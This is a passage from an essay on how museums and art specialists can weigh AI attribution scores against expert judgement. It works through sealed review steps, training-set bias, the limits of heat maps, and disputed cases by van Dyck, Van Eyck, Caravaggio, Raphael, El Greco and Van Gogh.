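Paintings need a further adjustment. Ownership records are evidence of who painted a picture, so Maar must see them at some point. She never needs to know the asking price, just as a fingerprint examiner never needs to know that the suspect has confessed, because a confession has no bearing on the ridges of a finger. For *Old Woman with a Candle*, the sequence might run as follows.

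| Step | What Maar receives | What she records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The panel, without its frame or label | The quality, condition and peculiarities of each part, including the hands |
| 2 | Secure works by the master and documented works by his assistants | Likenesses and differences, and a grade based on style alone |
| 3 | Ownership records and laboratory findings | A grade, and a probability for each candidate |
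| 4 | The classifier's error rates on studio pictures, and the photograph it used | What she will conclude from an acceptance and from a rejection |
| 5 | The score | Her final probabilities, with reasons for any departure from step 4 |
| 6 | The heat map | Any new observation, marked as made after seeing the map |

A registrar who takes no part in the judgement can send off the photograph and keep the result sealed until step 5. Step 1 comes before step 2 because if Maar has just spent an hour with the master's best hands, she may find traces of them in weak ones. A fingerprint examiner studies the smudged mark before the suspect's print for the same reason.

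At step 4, before she has any stake in the result, she works out how each possible result would change her estimate. Suppose she thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the picture is by the master and a 70 per cent chance that it is by his studio, and the classifier accepts 95 per cent of the master's pictures and 30 per cent of the studio's. An acceptance would raise her estimate for the master to 58 per cent, and a rejection would lower it to 3 per cent. Anyone who plans to raise their estimate after an acceptance but leave it unchanged after a rejection has made a mistake, because the possible revised estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must average out to the original estimate.

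When experts revise their entries, they keep the earlier versions in the file and record a date and reason for each change. A classifier score of 0.84 is a legitimate reason to change a probability by the amount worked out at step 4, but not to change the description of the hands. If Maar now thinks the hands are better than she wrote, she should name something that a colleague who has not seen the score could check, such as later overpainting that she had missed.

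### What the sequence costs

The main danger of asking experts to record a judgement before they see the score is that they will cling to it. Veterinary radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's advice were more likely to disagree with it, but less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they did. They also considered the advice less useful. Having committed themselves, they apparently felt less need for other views. Recording probabilities may make experts more willing to revise their judgement, because moving from 30 to 58 per cent is easier than withdrawing an attribution such as "studio of". It also helps if nobody outside the room sees the first entry until the decision is final.

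The procedure need not take much longer. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists took no longer when they had to give a provisional answer. An attribution already takes weeks, so the extra entries would hardly delay a purchase, though an auction house with a printing deadline may find six steps too many.

Keeping the score from the expert is harder in the art trade than in a police laboratory. A dealer who has paid for a high score will usually put it in the first email, and newspapers report the scores of famous pictures. If Maar already knows the score, the museum can ask a second specialist who has not heard it to carry out the first three steps, or at least write in the file that Maar knew it before she looked. Withholding ownership records is sometimes impossible too, because a specialist will recognise any picture that scholars have discussed in print.

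### Who chose the training pictures

Even when the algorithm's score is sealed so that it can't influence the expert, the expert's judgement can still influence the algorithm. A disputed portrait of the Spanish commander Don Diego Felipe de Guzmán, Marquis of Leganés, shows how this can happen.

The Tokyo Fuji Art Museum owns the version of van Dyck's portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán that scholars securely attribute to him, and the Fundación Santander in Madrid owns a second. Many scholars have attributed a third, disputed version to van Dyck's workshop or a close follower. Art Recognition's *Anthony van Dyck's Portrait of Don Felipe de Guzmán* describes how the company examined this third version with Nils Büttner, who had criticised the company's technology in 2023. The company assembled a training set of accepted van Dycks, which Büttner approved. He also examined the painting himself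 and concluded that van Dyck had not painted it. The classifier gave a 79 per cent probability that it was not authentic.

This account comes from the company, which has a commercial interest in a story about a critic who became a partner. Art Recognition writes that the model reached its conclusion "independently", which is true if it means that Büttner did not adjust the score and the program had no access to his opinion of the portrait. But Büttner's idea of a genuine van Dyck determined which examples the network learned from, so both judgements depended on it. If his view of van Dyck's manner is too narrow, he and the network may both reject a loosely painted original.

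How much this matters depends on which pictures Büttner approved. If nearly every van Dyck scholar would have chosen the same ones, his approval changed little and the agreement keeps most of its value. If he decided many borderline cases, the score partly reflects his own opinion. The company could test this by retraining the network on a list approved by a scholar who disagrees with Büttner about van Dyck, or on the original list without the works whose attribution rests mainly on Büttner's word. A result near 79 per cent against the portrait in both tests would support the claim of independence much better than the original score does.

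The agreement was also unsurprising, because earlier scholars had already rejected the portrait and a classifier with any skill at separating van Dyck from his workshop would probably have agreed with them. A harder test would use portraits on which Büttner disagrees with the earlier literature and for which a document later settles the attribution.

A scholar can still reasonably help choose the training works, since a list drawn up by engineers alone would probably be worse. The simplest remedy is to have one specialist approve the training works and another judge the painting, with neither knowing the other's conclusions. If an artist has only one leading specialist, it is probably better for that person to judge the painting, while the company trains on works documented by contracts or payments.

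### What a heat map can and cannot explain

A heat map may colour each area by its own score or by its influence on the result. Either way, it shows which areas of the picture the network responded to, but not which features in them. If the hands in *Old Woman with a Candle* are red, the network may have responded to the brushwork, the outline of the fingers, a pattern of cracks or light reflected from the varnish. Maar would need to know which, because only the brushwork and the outline are evidence of who painted the hands.

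A convincing map may not even reflect what the network learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced the weights of image classifiers with random ones, erasing what the classifiers had learned. With some mapping methods, the maps hardly changed. These maps mostly traced the edges of objects, and an outlined face or hand looks like a sensible explanation to anyone who expects the network to examine faces and hands. Grad-CAM, the method behind many of the maps in art reports, passed the test.

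Experiments on whether maps help people are discouraging. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas asked people to guess ages from photographs of faces. Showing them a model's guess made them more accurate. Adding a map of the areas behind the guess made no clear difference to their accuracy or trust, even when the map was random.

Other explanations do change behaviour, but without improving results. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested people on three tasks, including judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's recommendations improved people's results. Adding explanations brought no further improvement and made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was right. The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues likewise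 found no clear sign that explanations help people and AI together outperform the better of the two alone.

Physicians seem to respond to marked areas in a similar way. For *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues showed 220 physicians (132 of them radiologists) chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI. Some of the advice came with the important areas of the image marked, and some with similar X-rays from other patients.

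| Explanation | Physicians correct when the advice was right | Physicians correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Areas marked on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Similar X-rays from other patients | 85.3% | 26.1% |

On these figures, marked areas give the better overall result whenever the AI is right more than about a quarter of the time. The benefit came from physicians accepting good advice more often; the marked areas did not help them notice bad advice. Physicians also accepted advice sooner when it came with marked areas, whether it was right or wrong. A heat map will therefore probably not protect a museum against a wrong score.

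Maar can still use a map as a list of places to look again. To keep it from influencing her, the registrar could outline six areas of the panel, three that the map marks as unlike the master and three chosen at random. A colleague who knows nothing about the score would then judge the painting in each area. If the colleague faults the three marked areas and none of the others, the marked areas probably do differ from the master's work. Someone who faulted three of the six areas at random would get the same result one time in 20, so it is only a hint.

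### The Rembrandt system of October 2026

Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University, working with Arthur Wheelock, a former curator at the National Gallery of Art in Washington, have made the most developed attempt to build explanations into an attribution tool. *Rembrandt through the eyes of the machine* (Arias–Rosales, Wheelock and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier designed for collaboration with experts. The team built it with a curator's guidance, calibrated its scores to avoid over-confidence, added visual explanations and let users adjust its settings.

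The team collected 1,325 digitised paintings from public sources and the websites of 102 museums and collections (Pace, 2026, *Il quadro trovato in una soffitta nel Maine è davvero di Rembrandt?*). Rembrandt painted 311 of them. *Mesterséges intelligencia segíthet megkülönböztetni Rembrandt műveit tanítványai festményeitől* (Múlt-kor, 2026) breaks down the other 1,014: 158 are by his pupils, 223 by his teachers and contemporaries, and the rest by artists who influenced him or whose style earlier computer studies had found similar to his. This comparison set is far better than most, but less than a sixth of it is by pupils, the most likely alternative painters of a disputed Rembrandt.

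The program correctly classified 183 of 200 paintings it had not been trained on, or 91.5 per cent, which is compatible with a true accuracy of 87 to 95 per cent. It always rejected paintings by Delacroix, Raphael and Jan van Eyck with high confidence. It had the most trouble with works by Rembrandt's pupils and with pictures from the 1620s to 1650, so a buyer with a possible pupil's work should expect accuracy below 91.5 per cent.

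Calibration makes it useful to let the program skip pictures when its confidence is low. When the researchers let it skip about one picture in six, its accuracy on the rest rose to 95.8 per cent. These figures imply that it skipped about 33 pictures, including ten of the 17 it had got wrong, and that its accuracy on the skipped pictures would have been only 70 per cent. A curator could reasonably concentrate on those pictures, but seven mistakes remain among the rest.

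Arias–Rosales and colleagues also report a recall of up to 97.9 per cent. Recall is the share of genuine Rembrandts that the program accepts. It doesn't measure how many other paintings the program accepts. If the test had the same mix as the whole collection, it contained 47 Rembrandts, and accepting 46 of them gives 97.9 per cent. If no setting gave more than 183 correct answers, at least 16 of the other 153 paintings were also accepted at that recall. The likelihood ratio of an acceptance would then be about 9 at most, and lower when the alternative is that a pupil made the painting.

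The explanations combine heat maps with masking (covering part of a picture and scoring it again). In a portrait of a man in a plumed hat, the areas that most favoured an attribution to Rembrandt included the face, the cloak, the lower part of the hat and details of a gold chain and medal. Half of the most decisive points lay on the face and eyes. Múlt-kor notes that this fits the art historians' view that Rembrandt usually painted the faces himself. The network could also have produced this result if it had simply learned to use faces, which most of the portraits contain.

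Masking is a better test than a map alone because it measures how the score changes when an area is covered. No single detail accounted for the result for this portrait. Covering the feather raised the score, which could mean that a pupil painted it. But the score may also have risen because feathers are rare in the Rembrandts the network learned from, or because of the covering patch itself, since no training picture had one. To check, the researchers could cover feathers in securely documented Rembrandts and plain areas of the same size in this portrait. If the score rises only when this feather is covered, it is more likely that a pupil painted it.

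The team also scored a disputed portrait of a girl that came from an attic in Maine and sold for $1.41 million in 2024. The program gave the attribution to Rembrandt a score of 84.7 per cent, though the researchers say that considerable uncertainty remains. Even a perfectly calibrated score needs adjusting here, because it depends on the share of Rembrandts in the collection for which it was calibrated. If that share is 23 per cent, a score of 84.7 per cent corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 18. Someone who thinks that one such attic find in 20 is genuine would then put the probability that this one is genuine at 49 per cent.

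Wheelock judged 186 of the images without seeing the program's scores. His opinions matched the museums' catalogues 98.3 per cent of the time. That figure measures his agreement with other experts, some of whom he has worked with for decades, and he must have recognised many of the pictures. The program's results matched his opinions on 86.6 per cent of the images, a figure that would probably have been higher if the 186 had not included every picture the program got wrong. The match rose to 92.7 per cent for images the program classified with high confidence.

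The program's classification of attributions as clear or debatable also matched Wheelock's for 88.2 per cent of the pictures. Múlt-kor presents this as another sign of agreement between them. For a museum, the match suggests that the program's uncertainty is sensible, but also that its results will be least certain for the pictures a curator wants help with.

Wheelock's blind judgements follow the right order, but he helped build the system he was compared with, as Büttner did in the van Dyck study. The researchers also do not appear to have had curators judge the same paintings with and without the scores and maps, so it is still unknown whether the system makes curators more accurate, which is what a buyer most needs to know. The researchers say their results do not show that AI outperforms human experts, and one of them, Philip LeDuc, describes the outputs as statistical observations that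 do not amount to authentication. They plan to turn the system into an interactive application for museums. A trial before its release could give some curators the score alone, some the score with the maps, and some neither. It could include pictures on which the program is confidently wrong.

### Tools that return comparisons instead of verdicts

An algorithm can also supply evidence without offering an attribution, leaving the specialist to make the argument. Researchers at Zhejiang University in China developed ACPAS, an assistance system for specialists in ancient Chinese painting. According to Navigating.art, the system responds to a specialist's question by matching images, identifying seals, and searching historical texts, biographies and a database of seals. Its resources include thousands of paintings.

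Another tool from the same university, described in *ScrollTimes* (Zhang, Wong and colleagues, 2023), shows how such a search works. It covers 1,380 Chinese handscrolls, long paintings on silk or paper to which later owners added their seals and comments. These additions can serve as an ownership record, but reading them takes time. *Autumn Colors on the Que and Hua Mountains*, a famous scroll, has 168 seals and 36 inscriptions.

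The program first finds the seals and compares each with a gallery of 36,302 seal images to suggest whose it was. A language model picks out the people, places and dates in the inscriptions, and the program checks them against databases of historical figures. To find similar paintings, a neural network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and the program ranks the pictures by how similar their lists are. The historian receives a timeline of the scroll's owners, a set of comparable paintings and a separate view of the uncertain information.

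A specialist can check these results more easily than a score of 0.84, which gives her nothing comparable to examine. If the program matches a seal to a collector, she can put the two impressions side by side and look for a broken border or a misplaced stroke. If it retrieves a letter, she can read it. The tools also use evidence that a classifier leaves out, so their mistakes should overlap less with those of a connoisseur who judges by style.

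Forgers copy seals, so a correct match between a seal and a collector does not show that the collector pressed it onto the silk. A search also determines which comparisons a specialist sees. If it returns ten paintings by the master and none by his assistants, the results favor the master even though the search gives no attribution. The order of the list can matter too, as it did for the fingerprint examiners. Physicians who received similar X-rays were hardly better at rejecting wrong advice than those who received marked areas, but they also saw the AI's verdict, which a pure search tool would not provide.

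There is little evidence that these tools improve attributions. The developers of ACPAS evaluated its design with ten experts and researchers. Zhang and colleagues worked for about a year with six art historians, who helped set the requirements and then tried the system on their own research. Such trials can show whether specialists find a tool useful and what they want changed. To test whether it makes them more accurate, the developers would have to ask specialists to attribute works of known authorship, using the tool for half the works and ordinary library research for the rest.

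General-purpose AI models can now do some of this searching without a specially built database. *Tracing Nazi-seized artworks using Gemini 4* (Breen, 2026) describes using them for historical research and recalls that another historian used GPT-6.2 Astra to identify the anonymous author of an 1808 sketchbook. Breen believes such finds are possible in almost every field of history, though he expects people to keep supplying the interesting questions. His examples are successes, so they don't show how often the models fail, but a historian can check each one against the documents.

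Maar should use a search tool before the classifier. She could use it at step 2 to find comparable paintings and at step 3 to find documents, as long as it returns the assistants' work along with the master's and shows the results in random order. She should describe the panel before she searches, because seeing a row of similar hands painted by the master could influence her as much as the classifier's score.

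## Handling a disagreement between expert and algorithm

After the sealed sequence, Ines Maar may find that the classifier contradicts her. She recorded a 30 per cent chance that the master painted *Old Woman with a Candle*, and the classifier's acceptance raises it to 58 per cent. The higher figure assumes that the classifier is as reliable on this panel as it was on its test pictures, which may be false if a restorer repainted the hands. Her 30 per cent may also rest on a mistake. Before she changes the label, she needs to know whether there is a checkable reason that either judgement went wrong.

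### Six steps

1. Check the photograph and the condition of the work. The company should score a second photograph from another camera, then score the picture again without the areas that a conservator has marked as damaged or repainted.
2. Check whether the work lies within the model's range. The company should score accepted works that share the picture's unusual features, such as its size or support, after removing them from the training set. If the classifier rejects those too, its rejection of this picture means little.
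3. Change the comparison set and run the classifier again. The new set should include the most likely rival painters. If the picture may be a copy, the training set should leave out the original.
4. List what each party knows that the other does not, such as a payment in an account book or a pattern too fine for the eye.
5. Name a finding that would separate the hypotheses, and write down how probable it is under each before anybody looks for it.
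6. Leave the attribution open if nobody can name such a finding, or nobody can obtain it.

The first three steps are fairly cheap and sometimes resolve the disagreement. But Maar and the company have to agree on the reruns beforehand and keep every result, because an owner who can choose among the results will often get the one he wants. If each of five versions of a classifier wrongly accepts one studio picture in ten, and their errors are unrelated, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one of them will accept a given studio picture.

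A work still needs a label while its attribution is unresolved. Maar can keep "studio of", add that the master may have painted the panel, and name the evidence that would reopen the question. She should not rely on the score to settle the attribution just because the other evidence is inconclusive.

### Van Eyck's two Saint Francis panels

Two small, nearly identical paintings of Saint Francis receiving the stigmata, one in Turin and one in Philadelphia, are usually attributed to Jan van Eyck. In February 2026 the AI firm Art Recognition announced scores against his authorship of 91 per cent for the Philadelphia picture and 86 per cent for the Turin one. *AI on Van Eyck* (Busiakiewicz, 2026) reports that Till-Holger Borchert, a leading Van Eyck scholar, said this supported those who already considered both to be studio works. Maximiliaan Martens of Ghent University rejected the result. His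 main objection, according to Artnet News' *Van Eyck Attribution Dispute Pits Art Historians Against A.I. Firm*, is that Van Eyck's brushstrokes are barely visible even under a microscope, so a program can hardly learn to recognise them.

Martens also raised the pictures' condition as an objection. Paint and Painting's *AI challenges attribution of two Van Eyck panels* lists oxidised varnish, cracks, cleaning and retouching among the things a network could mistake for another painter's hand. The two museums could test this by sending maps of the retouched areas to the firm, which could then score only the rest. A score that stayed near 90 per cent would remove much of the objection.

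The panels may also lie outside the range of works the model can judge reliably. According to *Recognizing Van Eyck* (Luber 1998), the Philadelphia picture is in oil on vellum and measures only 12.4 by 14.6 centimetres, while the Turin version is on wood and more than twice as wide. Vellum could have affected the Philadelphia score, but it cannot explain why the Turin panel scored almost as badly. The obvious way to test the effect of vellum would be to run the model on other Van Eycks on parchment. The main candidates are miniatures in a manuscript called the Turin-Milan Hours, but those are mostly in tempera, and scholars dispute their attribution too.

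Art Recognition scored one undisputed Van Eyck, the Arnolfini portrait in London, at 89 per cent in his favour. This is reassuring only if the firm had kept the portrait out of the training set. With about 20 accepted paintings, the firm could train the network 20 times, leaving out a different painting each time, and count how many of the omitted paintings the network rejects. The two negative scores are not independent evidence, because the same network judged the same composition twice, and anything that misled it about one panel probably misled it about the other.

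Scholars have evidence that the network lacked. Luber describes the 1470 will of Anselme Adornes, a Bruges patrician, which mentions two pictures ascribed to Van Eyck that seem to match the Turin and Philadelphia panels. Infrared images of the Turin panel show that the artist freely altered the underlying drawing while painting, as Van Eyck typically did. Tree-ring analysis traced the wood of the Philadelphia panel to the same tree as the wood of two accepted Van Eycks.

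Much of this evidence also fits a studio picture. An assistant would have used wood from the same stock and could have painted over the master's drawing. Adornes wrote his will 29 years after Van Eyck died and might have called anything from the workshop a Van Eyck. So the scores and the documents may both be right, if Van Eyck designed the pictures and someone else did most of the painting.

Gallerix's *Artificial intelligence casts doubt on Jan van Eyck's authorship* reports that Noah Charney, who had expected the Turin version to pass, suggested that both panels derive from a lost original. The altered drawing is some evidence that the Turin panel does not, because a copyist has little reason to revise a finished design.

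Researchers would need securely attributed examples of both the master's paint and an assistant's to tell them apart. Luber notes that scholars know little about how Van Eyck's workshop operated, and there is no agreed body of work by its members. She wrote in 1998 that scholars had no consensus on who painted the two pictures, and Martens says there is still none. Until somebody identifies an assistant's work by other means, this attribution belongs at step 6.

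### The Badminton House Lute Player

Caravaggio's *Lute Player* exists in three versions. Nobody seriously questions the one in the Hermitage in St Petersburg, but the other two are disputed. One belongs to the Wildenstein collection, and the other came from Badminton House in England. Sotheby's sold the Badminton House version for £750 in 1969 as a copy "after Caravaggio", according to The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy* (2025). In 2001 it sold for £71,000 as "circle of Caravaggio". In September 2025 Art Recognition scored it at 85.7 per cent for Caravaggio. The firm gave the Wildenstein version 38 per cent, according to Art Recognition's *Caravaggio's Lute Player*.

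Clovis Whitfield, the dealer who has defended algorithms in the Financial Times, bought the picture in 2001. He still owns it (Busiakiewicz, 2025, *Caravaggio gets the AI Treatment*). Keith Christiansen, who had championed the Wildenstein version in 1990 as a curator at the Metropolitan Museum, wrote to Whitfield's partner in 2007 that no modern scholar would ever entertain the Badminton picture as a Caravaggio. In 2001 Sotheby's proposed Carlo Magnone, a seventeenth-century painter's assistant, as the likely author, and it told Hyperallergic that it stands by its cataloguing (*AI Company Says It Has Outsmarted Caravaggio Experts*).

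Whitfield's best evidence is Giovanni Baglione's 1642 biography of Caravaggio, which describes a painting of a lute player with a carafe of flowers, a window reflected in the water and dewdrops on the petals. The Badminton picture matches this closely. The Wildenstein version has musical instruments instead of flowers, which is a good reason to doubt that Baglione was describing that version. But a faithful copy of the picture he saw would match his description equally well, so the passage does little to distinguish an original from a copy.

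The score may have the same weakness. Since nobody disputes the Hermitage version, the training set probably included it. That picture also has the flowers and the marble table, so the Badminton version resembles it much more closely than the Wildenstein version does. A network that had learned the Hermitage composition could give the Badminton version a high score and the Wildenstein version a low one, regardless of who painted them.

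Art Recognition could check this by retraining without the Hermitage picture, or by scoring known copies of other Caravaggios while keeping the originals in the training set. Its comparison set consisted of works by Caravaggio's followers, who often painted their own compositions in his manner. A network that is good at rejecting those may still accept a careful copy. To raise the chance that a painting is authentic from 10 to 50 per cent, the classifier would have to accept real Caravaggios nine times as often as close copies.

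The firm calls its analysis a "tie breaker" and says that its agreement with Whitfield's research is "not merely additive". If both depend on resemblance to the Hermitage composition, together they are weaker evidence than the sum of the two. The term "tie breaker" doesn't fit well either, because most specialists considered the Badminton version a copy.

An X-ray might help. Substantial changes to the design under the paint would be evidence for Caravaggio, since copyists seldom make them. Finding none would be only weak evidence against him, because a painter repeating his own picture also has a finished design to follow. A payment to Magnone for a copy of the same size would be strong evidence against him. So far the score has made the picture better known but has not changed the position of Sotheby's or Christiansen.

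### Two systems and one Raphael

The de Brécy Tondo, a round painting of the Virgin and Child, closely resembles the central figures in Raphael's *Sistine Madonna*. In January 2023 researchers at the universities of Bradford and Nottingham compared the faces in the two pictures with facial recognition software. The Art Newspaper's *Clearly a copy from the 19th century* (2023) gives the results as 97 per cent similarity for the Madonnas and 86 per cent for the infants, where the researchers treated anything above 75 per cent as identical. Hassan Ugail of Bradford concluded that the two works were "undoubtedly by the same artist". Art Recognition's model gave an 85 per cent chance that the tondo was not by Raphael, as Holland recounts in *Masterpiece or cheap copy?*

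Most specialists thought Raphael did not paint the tondo. Angelamaria Aceto of the Ashmolean Museum, who had seen only a photograph, thought it looked like a copy, and another Raphael scholar dated it to the nineteenth century. According to the Anchorage Daily News (2023), proposed dates for the copy range from Raphael's lifetime to the nineteenth century. Art Recognition itself called the facial similarity "hardly surprising".

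Their objection can be stated as a likelihood ratio. A copyist tries to make the faces match, so a match is nearly certain if the tondo is a copy. Cammy Brothers, a historian of Renaissance art, goes further in Scientific American's *Mystery Portrait May Be a Raphael, Artificial Intelligence Suggests* and takes the exact resemblance as a sign of a later copy, because it isn't an interesting variation on the original. Suppose nine in ten careful copies would match this closely, but only half of the second versions that Raphael painted himself. The ratio is then 0.5/0.9, or about 0.6, so the match counts slightly against Raphael having painted the tondo, even though the 97 per cent may accurately measure how alike the faces are.

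The results from the face comparison and Art Recognition's classifier can both be correct, although We Wealth's *Authenticity in Art* considers the conflict between them surprising for a technology with a reputation for objectivity. The face comparison measured how closely two pairs of faces matched, while the classifier measured how much a whole painting resembled accepted Raphaels rather than other people's work.

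A real contradiction arose when Ugail tested the tondo with a newer model and reported that it was most likely by Raphael. That model may have been the classifier he and his colleagues published later in 2023. If so, its comparison set included much later painters such as Rembrandt, which gave it little chance to learn how a copy differs from an original. Art Recognition has since made its Raphael dataset public, so Ugail's team could train its own model on the firm's pictures and score the tondo again. If the result changed, the comparison set would explain the conflict; otherwise the cause would be the networks or the photographs.

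Laboratory work could narrow the range of dates. Materials that all fit Raphael's lifetime would make a Victorian copy unlikely but would not rule out his workshop or an early copyist. Verheyen (2026) used tree-ring dating, radiocarbon dating, X-ray fluorescence and infrared imaging to study copies of a fifteenth-century panel, and similar tests could establish much more about the tondo than a third algorithmic score. For now, most specialists regard it as a copy, the Bradford researchers attribute it to Raphael, and the algorithms' results have not changed either view.

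### Who finished El Greco's *Baptism of Christ*

El Greco began *The Baptism of Christ* around 1608 for a hospital in Toledo and still had it when he died in 1614. The hospital received it about ten years later, so scholars think that his son, Jorge Manuel, and perhaps others finished it. They usually credit El Greco with nearly all the upper half and Jorge Manuel with John the Baptist and a neighbouring figure in red, but they disagree about who painted Christ.

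Van Horn, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, tested this division without using any other paintings as examples. They scanned the height of the paint surface, chose 55 regions and cut each into one-centimetre squares. For every pair of regions, they repeatedly trained a network to tell which region a square came from. The network should learn to tell them apart if different people painted the two regions. If it does no better than chance, the same person probably painted both in the same way. The researchers linked the pairs that the network could not tell apart, then used a second program to find groups of regions with many links among them.

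On 25 small paintings by nine students, the method sorted every picture correctly by artist. On the *Baptism*, it found four groups that roughly follow the accepted division. One covers much of the top, another covers John the Baptist and Christ's torso and hands, and a third covers the centre and Christ's face. The fourth lies at the bottom, where another painter is known to have altered the landscape after delivery. But almost a third of all the links run between the first three groups, more than Van Horn and colleagues would expect if three separate artists had painted them.

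They measure this with modularity, the share of links that fall within groups minus the share expected if the links ran at random. The last column below is calculated from their figures and assumes groups of equal size, so it is approximate.

| Paintings | Groups | Modularity | Share of the possible maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student paintings | 9 | 0.875 | 98% |
| *The Baptism of Christ* | 4 | 0.341 | 45% |
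| *Christ on the Cross*, accepted as El Greco's own | 2 | 0.231 | 46% |

The raw figures exaggerate the contrast with the students, because modularity can be higher when there are more groups. The main finding still holds after adjusting for this, since the *Baptism* looks no more divided than a picture that scholars attribute entirely to El Greco.

Van Horn and colleagues had already done much of what the first three steps require. They left out cracked and damaged areas and got similar results when they repeated the analysis with different regions. The method's weakness is that it treats two regions as one artist's work when a network fails to tell them apart. Such failures should be more common between a father and a son who shared a workshop than between the nine students in their test, who chose their own techniques. The physicist Richard Taylor makes a similar point in Scientific American's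 *Did AI just solve the mystery*. Van Horn and colleagues reply that their network more often mistakes one artist for two than two for one, but they measured this on the same students.

Other explanations fit. One painter may have changed brushes, or several painters may have shared them. El Greco may have painted heavenly figures differently from earthly ones, and he may have suffered a series of strokes, one in 1608.

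Researchers could help resolve this disagreement by scanning securely attributed paintings by Jorge Manuel alongside late works by his father and running the same comparison. The links across the *Baptism* would be good evidence for a single painter if the network easily separates the two men, but very weak evidence if it cannot. Mark Hamilton, a computer scientist, likewise wants tests on old paintings whose authorship art historians already know. For now, the study has made the old division of the painting less secure without establishing a new one. Van Horn told Scientific American that the study is not definitive but has "muddied the waters".

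### The Oslo self-portrait

Later research has supported an algorithm's score at least once. The National Museum in Oslo bought a Van Gogh self-portrait in 1910, and from 1970 people openly questioned its authenticity because its history was incomplete and its colours seemed wrong for him. The Van Gogh Museum in Amsterdam has since confirmed that Van Gogh painted it. Art Recognition's *Vincent van Gogh, "Self-portrait"* states that the firm had already scored the picture at 97 per cent for Van Gogh.

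| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | The Oslo museum asks the Van Gogh Museum to study the portrait |
| 2019 | Art Recognition scores it, by the firm's own account, but publishes nothing |
| January 2020 | The Van Gogh Museum announces that the portrait is genuine |
| Afterwards | Art Recognition publishes its score |

Art Recognition's *Vincent van Gogh Self-Portrait?*, a later version of the firm's account, claims that the AI "simply got there first". The firm says it ran its analysis only weeks before the announcement, whereas the museum's research had started five years before it. The full study appeared in the February 2020 issue of The Burlington Magazine, so the museum's researchers had probably reached their conclusion by the time the firm ran its analysis.

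Experts attributed the Oslo self-portrait to Van Gogh using evidence that no classifier uses. According to the Van Gogh Museum's *Contested self-portrait (1889) in the Nasjonalmuseet Oslo really is a Van Gogh*, he told his brother in a letter of 20 September 1889 about a self-portrait he had attempted while ill, and this is the only known work that fits that description. Hansen adds in *A genuine van Gogh* that documents show the portrait was sold to a Paris dealer in 1896 by its first owners, the Ginoux couple, who were friends of the artist in Arles. The canvas and pigments match other pictures from the same months.

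The agreement may also be less impressive than it looks. Art Recognition took its training images from Jacob-Baart de la Faille's catalogue raisonné. *Nine Van Gogh 'fakes' that have emerged as the real thing* (Bailey, 2020) gives the portrait's number in that catalogue as F528. If the portrait was among the hundreds of training images, the network had already been trained to label it "Van Gogh", and a score of 97 per cent would be unimpressive. The firm does not say in either of its accounts that it left the portrait out. A training list without F528 and a dated copy of the score would make this good evidence for the classifier.

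### Why famous cases cannot give an error rate

A tally of wins and losses from cases such as Oslo and the tondo would mainly reflect how those cases became public. Newspapers report scores that contradict a museum or auction house, but have little reason to report scores that agree with the label. An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters. Experts and an algorithm each judge the same 200 pictures. Both are right about 165, only the experts are right about 18, only the algorithm is right about 12, and both are wrong about five. Later evidence settles ten of the 30 disagreements, four of them in the algorithm's favour.

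| Cases on the list | Algorithm right |
|---|---|
| All 200 pictures | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
| All the disagreements | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Settled disagreements that the firm publicises | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Settled disagreements that a critic collects | 0 of 6 (0%) |

Every row describes the same algorithm. The experts' accuracy changes just as much, from 91.5 per cent on all the pictures to 60 per cent on the disputed ones. The five pictures that both the experts and the algorithm got wrong are not among the disputed ones, and those mistakes are the hardest to discover.

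Owners influence which results become public before newspapers choose which to cover. Holland reports that Art Recognition's customers often include people who hope to sell an inherited painting. An owner who receives a low score has little reason to announce it. Whitfield chose to have his *Lute Player* analysed, but the firm's chief executive, Carina Popovici, concedes that museums gain little from a test that might cast doubt on their collections. Firms also choose which results to publish. A scholar asked Art Recognition to examine a series of Van Goghs that included the Oslo portrait, and the firm's two accounts give a score for that picture only. If the series had ten pictures and the network did no better than guessing, it would still have classified some of them correctly.

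Popovici also told Holland that when the firm tested many of Wolfgang Beltracchi's forgeries, "everything came out as fake". A program that rejected every picture would do equally well on that test, so the result is informative only alongside scores for genuine works by the artists Beltracchi imitated, with all the pictures photographed in the same way.

Few disputes between experts and algorithms are ever settled, and the one over *Samson and Delilah* in London's National Gallery is still open after five years. In 2021, Art Recognition's algorithm gave the painting a 91 per cent score against Rubens, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Peter Paul Rubens Really Paint 'Samson and Delilah'?* quotes a claim that every patch scored more than 90 per cent against him. A rival company's classifier narrowly attributed it to Rubens. The gallery still defends the attribution and says that no Rubens specialist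 has doubted it. A preparatory painting, an engraving and a painted view of the patron's house all support the view that Rubens painted this subject around 1609, but they can't prove that the London panel is the one he painted.

The disputes between expert and algorithm that get settled are unusual, because they involve pictures with a surviving letter, a traceable owner or a pigment of the wrong date. A classifier's record on those pictures may not hold for pictures without such evidence, which are the ones people most want scored. To produce a usable record, a firm would have to lodge every score with an independent body before the answer is known, and owners would have to agree in advance to let that body publish the results, including low scores.

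## Recording the decision and answering for it

A museum can keep a full record of its own decisions and state who answers for them, even though it can't make companies publish their low scores. Accountability requires a named person who decides, reasons that others can test, and a way to correct the result. If a file attributes a picture "on the basis of all the evidence, including AI analysis", a reader can't tell who decided or check the reasons. If Ines Maar writes that the hands in *Old Woman with a Candle* are weaker than in any secure work by the master, a colleague can compare photographs of the hands and disagree. To allow for correction, the museum needs somebody other than Maar to consider new evidence. It should also publish the old label beside the new one, so that people who relied on the old one learn of the change.

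### Whether answerable people check more

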